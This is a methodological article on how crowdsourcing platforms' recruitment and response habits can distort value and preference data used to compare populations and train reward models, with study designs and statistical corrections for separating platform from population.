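When researchers merge data from different platforms, a demographic group's answers can reflect the habits of the platform that supplied more of its members. As already shown, random clicking on MTurk could account for the education gap in the merged fairness data that Lerner and colleagues collected. The other groups fit the same pattern. Republicans, who were more common on MTurk, leaned towards accepting unequal treatment, while independents and LGBTQ+ people, who were more common on Prolific, leaned against it. But the differences for Republicans and LGBTQ+ people weren't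 significant, and all four comparisons could easily fit the pattern by chance, so platform effects are a possible explanation but far from an established one.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) avoids this problem by using only MTurk. In one of its studies, 173 workers rated how toxic posts were, and each post received two ratings from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black workers. But the team worded its recruitment adverts to attract Black and conservative workers. Conservatives who respond to such adverts may hold stronger political views than other conservatives on MTurk, so recruitment could still affect the groups differently.

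### People compared with models

Careless answers can also make a language model seem to agree less with people in one country than in another. Suppose a model gives the same answer as 90% of careful people in each country from the earlier example. It will match 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 88% of the answers in the first sample but only 78% in the second. A researcher could easily conclude that the model is biased toward the first country's values.

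GPT-4 matched the American labels in CREHate six percentage points more often than the Singaporean ones. To check whether noisy labels were responsible, Lee and colleagues kept only the posts on which all five annotators from a country agreed. GPT-4 matched 95.3% of these labels for the US and 87.1% for Singapore, so the gap didn't shrink.

This check effectively rules out random carelessness as the cause. Even if every annotator had a one-in-four chance of giving the wrong label at random, only about 0.4% of the unanimous labels would be wrong. But the check would not remove a bias that Tictag's workers share, so Lee and colleagues go too far in concluding that the problem must lie in the model.

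Zhang and colleagues compared the 15,000 people in their YouGov survey with 21 language models. They placed each person and model on two scales of values, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival to self-expression. The models' English responses clustered together and aligned with only 41% of people's preferences.

Some of the variation among people comes from the small number of prompts each person answered. Each person saw 20 prompts, about 14 of which concerned these two scales, and the scores excluded every choice of the default response. Since Americans chose the default 61% of the time, an American's score on each scale is based on roughly three choices, while a model's is based on all the relevant prompts. Someone with no leaning, who picked at random among the other three responses, would score exactly in the middle only about a quarter of the time. Careless answers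 would add to the variation.

The 41% could therefore be too high or too low, but the finding that models resemble one another doesn't depend on it. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four responses to a prompt was traditional or emphasized survival values.

### When the same rating means different things

A rating depends on a person's view and on how that person uses the scale. In the simplest version:

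recorded rating = a + b × true view

Here b is how closely the rating follows the view, and a is anything that raises or lowers the rating regardless of the view, such as a habit of agreeing. When a or b differs between two samples, the measurements are not equivalent, and the same rating can mean different things. If a and b are the same for every question within a sample, its averages may be misleading but will still rank the questions correctly. If a and b vary from question to question, the ranking can be wrong too.

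Suppose a survey compares two countries, using a different crowdsourcing platform in each. In both countries, 80% of people think children should obey their parents, and 70% think adults should be free to live as they like. The survey asks whether people agree that adults should have this freedom, but it measures obedience by whether they reject the statement "Children needn't obey their parents". On a platform where 5% of workers agree with everything, 76% appear to value obedience and 71.5% freedom. On one where 30% agree with everything, the figures are 56% and 79%. A researcher would report that the two countries rank obedience and freedom in opposite order.

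D3CODE may contain a milder version of this. Davani and colleagues sorted raters into six clusters by their answers to the moral questionnaire. Members of one cluster, mostly from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries, agreed most with all six kinds of values. Members of another, mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and East Asia, agreed least with nearly all of them. People in the first cluster may have stronger moral convictions, or they may just be more willing to answer "agree".

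A habit of agreeing can't explain all of the regional differences, because it should raise every score by a similar amount, and the regions differed far more on purity than on equality. The test statistic comparing variation between regions with variation within them was 204 for purity and 13 for equality.

Raters from North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% for raters from East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. People in China and Japan were probably less willing to admit confusion, since all the comments were in English and they are unlikely to have understood them better than Americans did. Davani and colleagues removed these answers from their later analyses, so some regions' data may contain more guesses.

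In CREHate, on the other hand, Americans were the least likely to say "I don't know", but both the question and the platform were different. Lee and colleagues suggest that MTurk's "Masters", who are highly experienced workers, may have avoided the option. The instructions warned everyone that giving this answer repeatedly could lead to rejection, and Masters had good records to protect. This looks more like a response effect than a national trait, although the study can't prove it.

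### More disagreement within groups, less between them

Random answers make the members of a group look more divided, and they also make different groups look more alike. If a share c of each group answers at random, the gap between the groups shrinks to (1 − c) times its true size. Suppose 80% of older people and 40% of younger people think an act is wrong. If 30% of each group answers at random, the measured figures become 71% and 43%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 28.

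Agreement between people falls even faster, because two people's answers match only by luck unless both answer carefully. If a share c of answers is careless, a chance-corrected agreement score shrinks to roughly (1 − c)² times its true value. With 30% careless answers, it falls by about half.

In CREHate, agreement was 0.46 among the American annotators and 0.34 among the Singaporeans. If true agreement was the same in both groups, random answers from only about 14% of the Singaporeans would produce the difference. They had all passed four attention checks, so the share who answered randomly may have been smaller than that. Singapore is also ethnically mixed, and its people may disagree more about which posts are hateful.

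Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe this as a general difficulty, citing interviews in which machine learning practitioners couldn't tell minority opinions from noise. Removing everyone who disagrees with the majority makes the data look better but also removes minority opinions, while keeping everyone leaves careless answers in the data.

A majority vote hides disagreement among annotators, but it can magnify a platform effect. If 50% of people on one platform and 55% on another call a post hateful, the majority of five random people will call it hateful 50% of the time on the first platform and 59% of the time on the second, so the gap grows from five points to nine.

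### What pooled answers do to reward models

Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the share of people who prefer a response into a difference in scores. If a share p prefers response A to response B, then:

score of A − score of B = log(p / (1 − p))

When 80% prefer A, the reward difference is 1.39. If 30% of answers are careless, the recorded share falls to 71% and the reward difference to 0.90, though the reward model still ranks A first.

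Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in four preference datasets. With 30% of the labels swapped, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy but became much less confident. Someone who clicks at random picks the right response half the time, so swapping 30% of the labels is like having 60% of the answers chosen at random. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated error rates between 5% and 38% and found that Bradley-Terry models lost more performance than a simpler classifier.

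Real datasets may contain a lot of noise, but estimates of it are hard to interpret. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software to flag labels that were probably wrong. It flagged 1.4% of one dataset, 39% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and 48% of a dataset built from Reddit.

Many of the flagged labels are probably minority opinions or close calls rather than errors, since if 48% of the choices between two responses were wrong, they would be little better than coin tosses. Shen and colleagues found that the paired responses in Anthropic's data are often very similar, which makes close calls likely. The software flagged only 6% of UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a language model. A single model may be more consistent than a crowd, but consistency doesn't make it a better guide to what people value.

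Reward models don't seem to learn which questions divide people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses was about as large when annotators had disagreed about which was better as when they had agreed, even after the model was trained on every annotator's label. A developer therefore can't rely on these scores to find where annotators on two platforms disagreed.

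Systematic differences between platforms are more dangerous than random ones because they can reverse the majority preference. Suppose 55% of people prefer a blunt response to a cautious one, and one platform records this accurately. On another, workers have to justify their choices to an auditor, and only 40% choose the blunt response. If each platform supplies half the data, the recorded share is 47.5%, and the reward model learns to score the cautious response higher. Random clicking would, on average, move the share toward 50% but not past it.

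*PrefMoE* (2026) tested how reward models handle conflicting preferences in simulated control tasks. As the number of annotators grew from 10 to 100, with total comparisons fixed, ordinary reward models got worse. A filter designed to remove wrong labels gave little protection because the annotators disagreed by applying different standards, not by making mistakes. A model that learned several standards separately held up better. Simulated annotators differ greatly from people judging chatbots, but workers following two platforms' habits would create the same kind of conflict.

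Lerner and colleagues trained models on fairness judgments from different demographic groups, using people's guesses about what the average American would say. The training group affected the models' accuracy, but models weren't reliably most accurate on the group they were trained on. Some groups were easier to predict regardless of the training data. For example, a model trained on everyone scored 67% on independents and 59% on Democrats. Lerner and colleagues don't know why. Some groups' answers may have contained less noise, in which case part of the model's apparent unfairness would come from how participants were recruited.

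None of these experiments trained one reward model on Prolific workers' choices and another on MTurk workers' choices between the same responses. They show the effects that noise and conflict can have, but not how much real platforms contribute to those effects.

### When comparisons survive

A platform effect could explain a difference without being the likely explanation. If no more than 30% of the answers on either platform are random clicks, those clicks can't create a gap of more than 15 points between two populations that agree on a two-option question. They also can't move a majority past 50%. When most people in one sample call an act wrong and most in another call it acceptable, the difference must have some other cause, such as real disagreement, a habit of agreeing with whatever statement is shown, or differences in who joins each platform.

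Comparisons between groups also remain useful when a platform affects every group equally. If all the groups come from one platform and 20% of the people in each group click at random, every gap shrinks by a fifth but none changes direction. The study will understate the differences in values, which is a much less serious error than reporting differences that don't exist.

D3CODE comes close to holding the platform constant across regions, because all its raters came through one survey pool and passed the same five control questions. Davani and colleagues compared how much raters in each region agreed with one another and with everyone else. In six of the eight regions, agreement within the region was significantly higher, by 15% to 36%, and a change of supplier can't explain that difference.

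Even when one vendor recruits everyone, the samples can differ in age between countries. Community Alignment used a single vendor, but 74% of its Indian workers were aged 18 to 34, compared with 42% of its American workers. The gap hardly narrows in the demographically balanced version (67% and 40%), because Zhang and colleagues matched each country's sample to its own population of AI users. That is the right choice for describing those users, but differences between the Indian and American responses may still be partly due to age.

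## Study designs and statistical methods that separate platform from population

When each country's answers come from a different platform, no statistical method can separate the effect of the country from the effect of the platform. A crossed design avoids this problem by recruiting each population through each platform and asking everyone the same questions. The dates, pay and filters should match too, because any mismatch becomes part of the measured platform difference.

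### Two populations on two platforms

Suppose researchers recruit 500 Americans and 500 Germans on each of two platforms and ask whether an act is acceptable. The following shares say yes:

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 70% (A1) | 64% (A2) |
| Germans | 60% (G1) | 62% (G2) |

These four numbers give three estimates:

population difference = (A1 + A2)/2 − (G1 + G2)/2 = 67 − 61 = 6 points

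platform difference = (A1 + G1)/2 − (A2 + G2)/2 = 65 − 63 = 2 points

interaction = (A1 − G1) − (A2 − G2) = 10 − 2 = 8 points

The interaction measures how much the gap between the countries depends on the platform. A researcher who used only platform 1 would report a gap of 10 points, and one who used only platform 2 would report a gap of 2 points.

The design measures the interaction much less precisely than the population and platform differences. When answers are near 50%, each cell has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 points. The standard error is also 2.2 points for the population difference, averaged over the platforms, and for the platform difference, but it is 4.5 points for the interaction. The 6-point population difference is therefore fairly well supported, but the 8-point interaction could be due to chance. Halving the interaction's standard error would take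 2,000 people per cell, or 8,000 in all. Researchers who can't recruit that many should report the population difference on each platform separately, and shouldn't take a nonsignificant interaction as proof that the difference is the same on both.

Matching everything across platforms is hard in practice. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, came close to a crossed design by giving Americans of all ages the same tasks and questions on six platforms in 2021. They wanted 210 people per platform, spread evenly over the adult age range. But MTurk let them request only three broad age groups, and some panels sent many more older people than the researchers had requested. Mean age ranged from 46.6 on MTurk to 63.0 on Qualtrics. Workers on MTurk, Prolific and CloudResearch's filtered version of MTurk received $4,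 while each panel set its own pay.

The dates of data collection matter because a platform's participant pool can change within weeks. Cohen and colleagues mention a blogger who promoted Prolific in July 2021 to an audience of mostly young women, which distorted the pool's demographics. If the American half of a study had run in June and the German half in August, researchers could have mistaken the effect of the blogger's followers for a national difference.

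Even a perfectly matched crossed design can't show whether a country's pool is unusual on every platform. Suppose both platforms attract Germans who are 8 points more accepting than other Germans, and Americans who are 2 points more accepting than other Americans. Both platforms will understate the gap by 6 points, and the platform-by-country interaction will be zero. A third platform would help only if it recruits people differently, for example by sending letters to random addresses.

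### Randomising pay and rules

A crossed design combines enrolment and response effects in a single platform difference. To measure a response effect, researchers can vary one rule within a platform. All workers accept the study on the same terms. Half of them, chosen at random, then read that the researchers will approve every completed submission, while the other half read the usual warning about rejections. Because the assignment is random, any systematic difference in the answers comes from the message. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 3.2 percentage points.

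Pay is more complicated because a better-paid study also attracts different people. Three randomly assigned groups can separate the two effects:

| Group | Advertised pay | Actual pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $1 | $3, announced after workers accept |
| 3 | $3 | $3 |

response effect of pay = group 2 − group 1

enrolment effect of pay = group 3 − group 2

Each worker must see only one of the adverts. The design also assumes that a pleasant surprise doesn't itself change answers, but grateful workers may try harder.

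An experiment's result may apply only to the platform where researchers ran it. Albert and Smilek (2023), in *Comparing attentional disengagement between Prolific and MTurk samples*, gave people an attention task in which errors carried either an 80% or a 20% chance of losing points. The higher risk improved performance on MTurk but not on Prolific, where people were already paying close attention. Researchers who want to know how workers' fear of having their work rejected affects their moral judgments should therefore run the experiment on every platform they compare.

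### Asking the same people twice

Pay and rejection warnings are only two of the many ways in which platforms differ. To measure the whole response effect, researchers need to know how one platform's workers would have answered on the other. Let M(1, 2) be the average answer that people recruited through platform 1 would give under platform 2's conditions. The platform effect then splits into two parts:

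M(2, 2) − M(1, 1) = [M(2, 2) − M(1, 2)] + [M(1, 2) − M(1, 1)]

The first bracket is the enrolment effect, and the second is the response effect. Ordinary data contain M(1, 1) and M(2, 2) but not M(1, 2).

Survey researchers face the same problem when some people answer online and others speak to an interviewer. *Disentangling mode-specific selection and measurement bias in social surveys* (Buelens, van der Laan and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which Statistics Netherlands randomly assigned 8,800 people to answer a survey online, on paper, by telephone or face to face. Four to eight weeks later, interviewers approached nearly all of them, including those who hadn't answered the first time. The second interview repeated some questions, which showed how the people who answered online differed from those who would talk to an interviewer.

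| Question | Face to face | Online | Gap due to who answered | Gap due to how they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 56.1% | 65.1% | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Crimes suffered per 100 people in a year | 41.6 | 56.2 | −1.1 | 15.7 |
| Sometimes feels unsafe | 22.4% | 28.5% | −0.2 | 6.3 |

The online survey reached more people with jobs, so the employment gap was almost entirely an enrolment effect. The gaps in crime and fear were almost entirely response effects. A single dataset can therefore need different corrections for different questions. These figures don't predict the size of platform effects, because the difference between an online survey and an interview is probably much larger than the difference between two websites.

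Repeating a question can change the answer, and a later Dutch experiment included a control group for this reason. Schouten, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposition of mode-specific measurement biases and selection biases in health statistics*, started with people who had completed a health survey online in 2022. They randomly invited some to repeat it face to face and others to repeat it online. About half of each group did so, and the researchers weighted the answers to make up for those who didn't. The estimate is:

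response effect = (second answer face to face − first answer online) − (second answer online − first answer online)

In face-to-face interviews, 55.9% of respondents said they had used non-prescribed medicine, compared with 40.7% online. The share reporting psychological distress fell from 13.4% to 8.0%. Interviewers seem to have reached less healthy people than the web survey did, but people also described themselves as healthier to an interviewer. The enrolment and response effects therefore partly cancelled out, and the raw gap understated both.

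Schouten and colleagues did not subtract the control group's changes, because none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. But this choice matters for some questions. The share of people who counted as active enough was 7.7 points lower face to face, and it also fell by 4.6 points in the control group, which answered online again. Subtracting that change would leave an effect of 3.1 points, about the size of its standard error.

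The equivalent study for platforms would recruit people registered on both. Half would answer on platform 1 first and half on platform 2 first, and everyone would answer again on the other platform several weeks later. Klausch, Schouten and Hox (2014), in *The use of within-subject experiments for estimating measurement effects in mixed-mode surveys*, recommend measuring the same people twice because demographic traits usually predict the answers only weakly. This design also saves money because it needs fewer answers for the same precision. If 500 people answer a yes-or-no question twice and their two answers correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for two separate groups of 500.

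About a third of the workers in the survey by Soprano and colleagues had done repeated studies on another platform, so some people do use more than one. But they are probably more experienced than most workers, and may react differently to pay and rules. They may also remember a moral dilemma and repeat their answer, which would hide a response effect. Using similar but not identical dilemmas, and randomizing which set comes first, would reduce that problem.

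Official records can replace the second interview for factual questions. In *Effects of mixing modes on nonresponse and measurement error*, Sakshaug, Beste and Trappmann used linked administrative data to separate nonresponse error from measurement error in a German panel survey. This doesn't work for values, because no official record contains people's real views on a subject like euthanasia.

### A small random sample as a benchmark

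None of these designs reaches people who never join a platform. A probability sample can show how far platform users' answers are from everyone else's. It is expensive, but it can be much smaller than the main dataset.

Sen and Lahiri (2024), in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, used six surveys that Pew Research Center ran in June and July 2021, each with about 5,000 Americans. Three surveys drew respondents from panels that recruit people by mail at random addresses, and three used opt-in panels. They chose 12 yes-or-no questions for which government surveys provided good benchmarks, such as whether people had received food stamps.

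With Pew's own weights, one opt-in sample was off by an average of 8.7 points, compared with 2.5 for one of the random samples. Sen and Lahiri then weighted people by their estimated chance of being in the opt-in sample, and the error rose to 9.1 points. The main problem was that some people said yes to everything, which better weights couldn't fix. The opt-in surveys put the share receiving at least three of four government benefits at 6% to 11%, but the true figure was 0.1%.

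Correcting the answers worked better. Sen and Lahiri compared two of the opt-in samples with two of the random ones to estimate the error for each question and age group, and subtracted it from the third opt-in sample. That sample's largest error fell from 22 points to 9. They then combined the corrected result with the third random sample:

combined estimate = [V_O × R + V_R × (O − B)] / (V_R + V_O)

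R is the random sample's result, O is the opt-in result, and B is the estimated bias of the opt-in sample. V_R and V_O are the squared standard errors of R and O, so the more precise sample gets more weight. When the random sample had 500 people, combining it with the opt-in sample reduced the average error from 4.5 points to 3.3. With all 4,912 people, the error fell only from 2.4 points to 2.3.

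The bias, B, has to be estimated from other data. If researchers calculate it by subtracting R from O in the same two samples, the formula gives back R. The formula also treats B as exact, which can make the result look far too certain. Suppose a random sample of 500 gives 60%, an opt-in sample of 5,000 gives 68%, and the bias is estimated at 6 points. The combined estimate is 61.8%, with over 90% of the weight on the opt-in sample. If the bias could easily be 3 points higher or lower, V_O should include that uncertainty, which reduces the opt-in sample's weight to about a third and the estimate to 60.7%.

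Random samples also have gaps. The three randomly recruited panels had response rates of only 3% to 7%, counting everyone who refused to join, dropped out or ignored the survey as a nonrespondent. Moral questions also have no government figures to check the answers against. A random sample is still a useful comparison, especially if it includes the questions on which the platforms disagree most.

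### Weighting the answers in an existing dataset

Analysts of an existing dataset have to work with whatever its builders recorded. Weighting needs each person's traits and the shares of those traits in the target population. Each person in a group then gets the weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Eckman, Ma and colleagues applied this to AI training data in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025). In their example, two groups each make up half the population, but the first supplies two-thirds of the annotators. The weights are 0.75 for the first group and 1.5 for the second. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the developer can include every annotation from the second group twice.

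They tested the method on 3,000 tweets by simulating two groups, one more likely than the other to find tweets offensive. A model trained on the adjusted data predicted the share of people who would be offended about as well as one trained on a balanced pool. Models trained on unbalanced pools predicted that share less accurately but were about as good at classifying tweets as offensive or not, so a developer who checks only classification accuracy could miss the problem. The adjustment didn't help with hate speech, a much rarer label, except on tweets that had divided the original annotators.

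Weighting assumes that the people who remain in an underrepresented group are typical of those who are missing. Eckman and colleagues ensured this in their simulation by deleting annotators from one group at random. On a real platform, the older people who joined may be unlike the older people who didn't. Duplicating the answers of those who joined also adds no information, so an analyst who treats the copies as new people will get standard errors that are too small.

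Weighting by demographics can make an estimate worse when the people who join a platform are not typical of their demographic groups. Suppose that 40% of younger people and 60% of older people approve of an act, and that each group makes up half the population, so the true figure is 50%. On a platform, approval is 10 points higher in both groups, and 80% of the workers are young. The raw result is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%. Weighting the groups equally gives 60%, which increases the error from 4 points to 10, because the surplus of young workers had lowered the raw result by 6 points.

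After weighting, the remaining error is:

sum over groups of (population share × (platform average − true average))

Weighting a platform sample to match the population corrects each group's share of the sample, but not the group's average answer. Using more detailed groups helps only if the people within each group answer more like their counterparts off the platform.

Demographic traits may be especially weak controls for moral questions. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) found no significant relationship between annotators' demographic traits and their questionnaire scores on five moral foundations. This doesn't prove that there is no relationship, but it suggests that matching a sample on age and gender may do little to match it on moral values. In the survey about moral concern for AI, measured traits explained almost none of the gap between platforms.

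Even good predictors leave a lot of room for error. Buelens and colleagues could adjust for people's answers to the same questions in another interview, which are far more useful than their age. On a scale where 1 means the predictors hadn't narrowed the range of possible bias, the remaining range was 0.91 for being a victim of crime and 0.72 for neighborhood nuisance. *Adjusting measurement bias in sequential mixed-mode surveys using re-interview data* (2015) warns that studies relying on demographic data alone may contain a bias of unknown size.

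More advanced methods share this weakness. *nonprobsvy* (2025) describes free software that can weight an opt-in sample, predict the missing population's answers, or do both. Doing both gives a good answer if either the weighting model or the prediction model is right, but both models will be wrong if an unmeasured trait affects who joins and what they think. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) quotes advice to avoid opt-in panels when the main aim is an accurate population figure, but argues that the panels are useful enough to justify developing better adjustments.

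### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Weighting becomes unstable when groups are small. If only two women over 70 without a degree took part, their answers could get very large weights. Multilevel regression with poststratification handles this by using answers from similar people to help estimate each group's answers. It needs each participant's answers and traits, and population counts for every combination of those traits.

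The analyst first fits a model that predicts an answer from age, education, region and other traits. The model pulls estimates for small groups towards what it would expect from people with similar traits. If all four people in a group say yes, but the model expects 60% and such groups usually differ from its expectations by about 10 points, the estimate will be about 66%. The analyst then averages the estimates using the population counts:

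population estimate = sum of (number of people in group × group estimate) / total population

The method, like weighting, assumes that people on the platform answer the same way as other people with the same combination of traits. If they don't, it reduces random error but doesn't remove the resulting bias. It can also fail because nobody has population counts for each combination. Census tables combine age, sex and education, but rarely add religion or chatbot use, which may matter more for preference data.

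If a model includes a term for platform, the analyst has to choose a value for that term to produce a population estimate, but most people aren't on any platform. Averaging over Prolific and Connect estimates the average answer across those two platforms, which may be wrong for the public if both attract the same unusual people. A probability sample of the public can provide a reference point.

### Anchor items and vignettes

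The same rating can mean different things in two datasets, as the formula *recorded rating = a + b × true view* showed. Anchor items, or questions that both datasets ask in exactly the same way, can help detect this. For a test of measurement invariance, the analyst needs several items that are supposed to measure the same value, such as loyalty. The test has three steps:

1. Check that the same items belong together in both samples.
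2. Check that each item's b is the same in both, so that a stronger view changes the rating by the same amount.
3. Check that each item's a is the same, so that people with equal views give equal ratings.

At the second and third steps, the analyst forces the values to be equal across samples and checks whether the model fits noticeably worse. Only samples that pass all three steps have comparable averages. If one sample scores 5 points lower on two loyalty items and 20 points lower on a third, the third item probably means something different to people in that sample. The analyst can let that item's *a* vary between samples and compare them using the other two items.

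Testing whether a measure works the same way in two samples requires anchor items, which are items already known to work the same way in both. *Data from students and crowdsourced online platforms do not often measure the same thing* (Logan, 2023) recommends a study by Alley, Axt and Flake that ran such tests on students and online workers. Comparisons often failed the tests, and some tests were impossible because no item could serve as an anchor. In one comparison, though, only one item differed by more than a small amount, so a failed test doesn't always invalidate the results. Alley and colleagues also warn against assuming that two crowdsourced samples are equivalent.

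Passing the test doesn't prove equivalence. If workers on one platform tend to agree with statements and so add half a point to every rating, all the items shift together, and the analyst will mistake the shift for a real difference in loyalty. Reversed items help expose this habit.

For preference data, an anchor could be a fixed prompt with the same candidate responses in every dataset. If 70% of one dataset's American workers prefer a response and only 55% of another's do, the prompt and the wording of the responses can't explain the gap. But if one dataset's workers are American and the other's are German, the gap could be due to either the country or the platform.

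Anchoring vignettes check how each person uses a scale. Suppose a survey asks people to rate how religious they are from 0 to 10, and then to rate two fictional people. Anna prays every day, while Ben attends church only for weddings. One worker gives herself 7, Anna 8 and Ben 3. Another gives himself 5, Anna 6 and Ben 2. The analyst places both workers between Ben and Anna, even though their own ratings differ by two points. Vignettes also help catch careless workers, who may rate Ben as more religious than Anna.

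The method assumes that everyone sees Anna and Ben in the same way and rates them by the standard they use for themselves. That is reasonable for self-descriptions but not for moral verdicts. If the vignettes describe a small theft and a large one, people's ratings may differ because they disagree about theft. Using these ratings to correct other verdicts would then remove some of the moral disagreement the dataset is supposed to measure.

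### Adding platform and worker terms

If many workers judged the same items, a model can estimate separate terms for the item, the worker and the platform:

log-odds of choosing A = item term + worker term + platform term

To fit a model that separates platform from population, the analyst needs worker identifiers, several answers from each worker and items that appear on more than one platform. A simple version of the model assumes that a platform shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every item. Letting the platform term vary by item is usually safer, because a tendency to agree affects some items more than others.

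A statistical model can't make up for a badly designed dataset. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) modeled annotations by 400 people on MTurk, with separate terms for items and workers. The model could distinguish a worker who tended to label statements as agreeing from a statement that did agree, but it couldn't estimate the effect of using MTurk because all the workers came from there. If every country in a dataset has its own platform, some software will still report separate country and platform effects, but these will come from the analyst's assumptions.

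Worker terms are also easy to overinterpret, because they can improve a model's predictions without accurately describing the workers' moral outlooks. In *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), a model learned a bias for each annotator who labelled the moral content of texts. These biases didn't match the annotators' observed habits very well, with an average distance of 0.446 on a measure where 0 means identical. Replacing them with the observed habits gave similar predictions.

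Adding a platform term can even create a false relationship. Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2025), in *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?*, explain how this happens when people with certain traits and opinions choose different ways of answering. Suppose a combined sample has 200 religious and 200 nonreligious people, and half of each group likes AI. Nonreligious people and AI fans both tend to use platform 2:

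| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious, likes AI | 50 | 50 |
| Religious, doesn't like AI | 90 | 10 |
| Not religious, likes AI | 10 | 90 |
| Not religious, doesn't like AI | 50 | 50 |

On platform 1, 36% of religious people like AI, compared with 17% of nonreligious people. On platform 2, the figures are 83% and 64%. Within each platform, religious people seem 19 points more favorable toward AI, even though religion makes no difference in the combined sample. A regression with a platform term compares people within platforms, so it would produce this false gap.

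This is called collider bias. Leaving out the platform term avoids it here but leaves any response effects in the data. Tomova and colleagues point out that both problems will often occur together and that analysts generally can't tell which is larger. If the traits that affect people's choice of platform are known, including them may help, but not when the opinion itself affects the choice.

They suggest using outside evidence about the size of the response effect instead. If a randomised experiment finds that a rejection warning lowers approval by 1 to 5 points, an analyst can add 1 point to the results from a platform with such a warning, then repeat the analysis adding 5 points instead. If the conclusion changes under either adjustment, the data aren't strong enough to support it.

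### Bounds on careless and AI-assisted answers

Sometimes an analyst knows roughly how many answers are bad but not which ones, or what they say. Bounds give the range of true values that fit the data. Let p be the observed share saying yes and c the largest plausible share of bad answers. At one extreme, all the bad answers are yes, and at the other, all are no:

lowest true share = (p − c) / (1 − c)

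highest true share = p / (1 − c)

Any result below 0% becomes 0%, and any result above 100% becomes 100%. If 60% say yes and up to 10% of answers are bad, the true share of yes answers among the other respondents is between 55.6% and 66.7%. If up to 30% are bad, it is between 42.9% and 85.7%.

Bounds can show whether bad answers alone could explain a difference between two datasets. Suppose 60% say yes on a platform where at most 2% of answers are bad, and 50% say yes on one where at most 10% are. Among the good answers, the yes rate is between 59.2% and 61.2% on the first platform and between 44.4% and 55.6% on the second. The gap is therefore at least 3.6 points, before allowing for sampling error. If up to 20% of the second platform's answers could be bad, its range widens to between 37.5% and 62.5%, and the gap could disappear.

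The method assumes that c is an upper limit. Attention checks miss some careless people, and nobody has a reliable count of AI-assisted answers. Xu and Malkin acknowledge that they had no ground truth for which responses were AI-written. They cite a study in which up to 45% of participants copied or pasted text, and treat this as an upper limit on AI use. With c at 45%, an observed 60% gives a range of 27% to 100%, which is too wide to be useful. Even 45% isn't a strict limit, because someone can read an AI's answer on a phone and type it in.

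Bounds that allow for selective enrolment are even wider unless the analyst assumes something about who joins. If a panel includes 2% of the population and 60% of its members say yes, the true share could be anywhere from 1.2% to 99.2%. The analyst can get more useful bounds by assuming a limit on how strongly the opinion affects enrolment. If people who say yes are between half and twice as likely as others to enter the sample, the true share is between 43% and 75%. The French evidence on panel members and political expression makes it unwise to assume a much smaller effect without checking.

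### What every dataset should record

All these methods depend on information that researchers have to save while they collect the data. Díaz and colleagues ask dataset builders for the exact instructions and for an explanation of how individual answers became the final labels. But their 2022 list doesn't ask for collection dates, the number of rejected submissions or any rules about AI tools. A minimum record would include the following:

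| Record | What to include | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Its name, and any outside panels it used | Spotting overlapping pools and setting up a crossed design |
| Dates | First and last day of each wave | Separating changes in the pool from changes in opinion |
| Filters | Every requirement and quota, with the number of people removed at each step | Checking whom the filters excluded |
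| Pay | Advertised and actual pay, bonuses and median time | Comparing incentives across datasets |
| Rejections | Their number and reasons, and what workers knew beforehand | Estimating the pressure to give a safe answer |
| Worker identifiers | A random code that stays the same across tasks and waves | Weighting workers equally and fitting worker terms |
| Process logs | Time per item, order of the options, tab switches and pasting | Setting limits on careless and AI-assisted answers |
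| AI policy | Its exact wording, the checks used and what happened to flagged answers | Comparing datasets with different rules |

Filters that depend on people's opinions need particular care. In a made-up example of good documentation, Díaz and colleagues describe a team that excludes annotators who don't label certain tweets as toxic. The team may have good reasons, but its dataset can't show how many people in the pool considered those tweets harmless. Someone who sees only the labels, and not the documentation that discloses the exclusion, will find surprisingly high agreement.

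Detailed records can also identify people. Xu and Malkin collected keystrokes, mouse movements and internet addresses, and told participants so in the consent form. Most analysts need only summaries of these logs, such as the time spent on each item and whether the person pasted any text. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) recorded annotators' traits, including age, income, religion, politics and moral values, but provides them only on request to protect the annotators' privacy. Builders of other datasets could also provide worker codes and logs only on request, and publish the rest of the record with the data.
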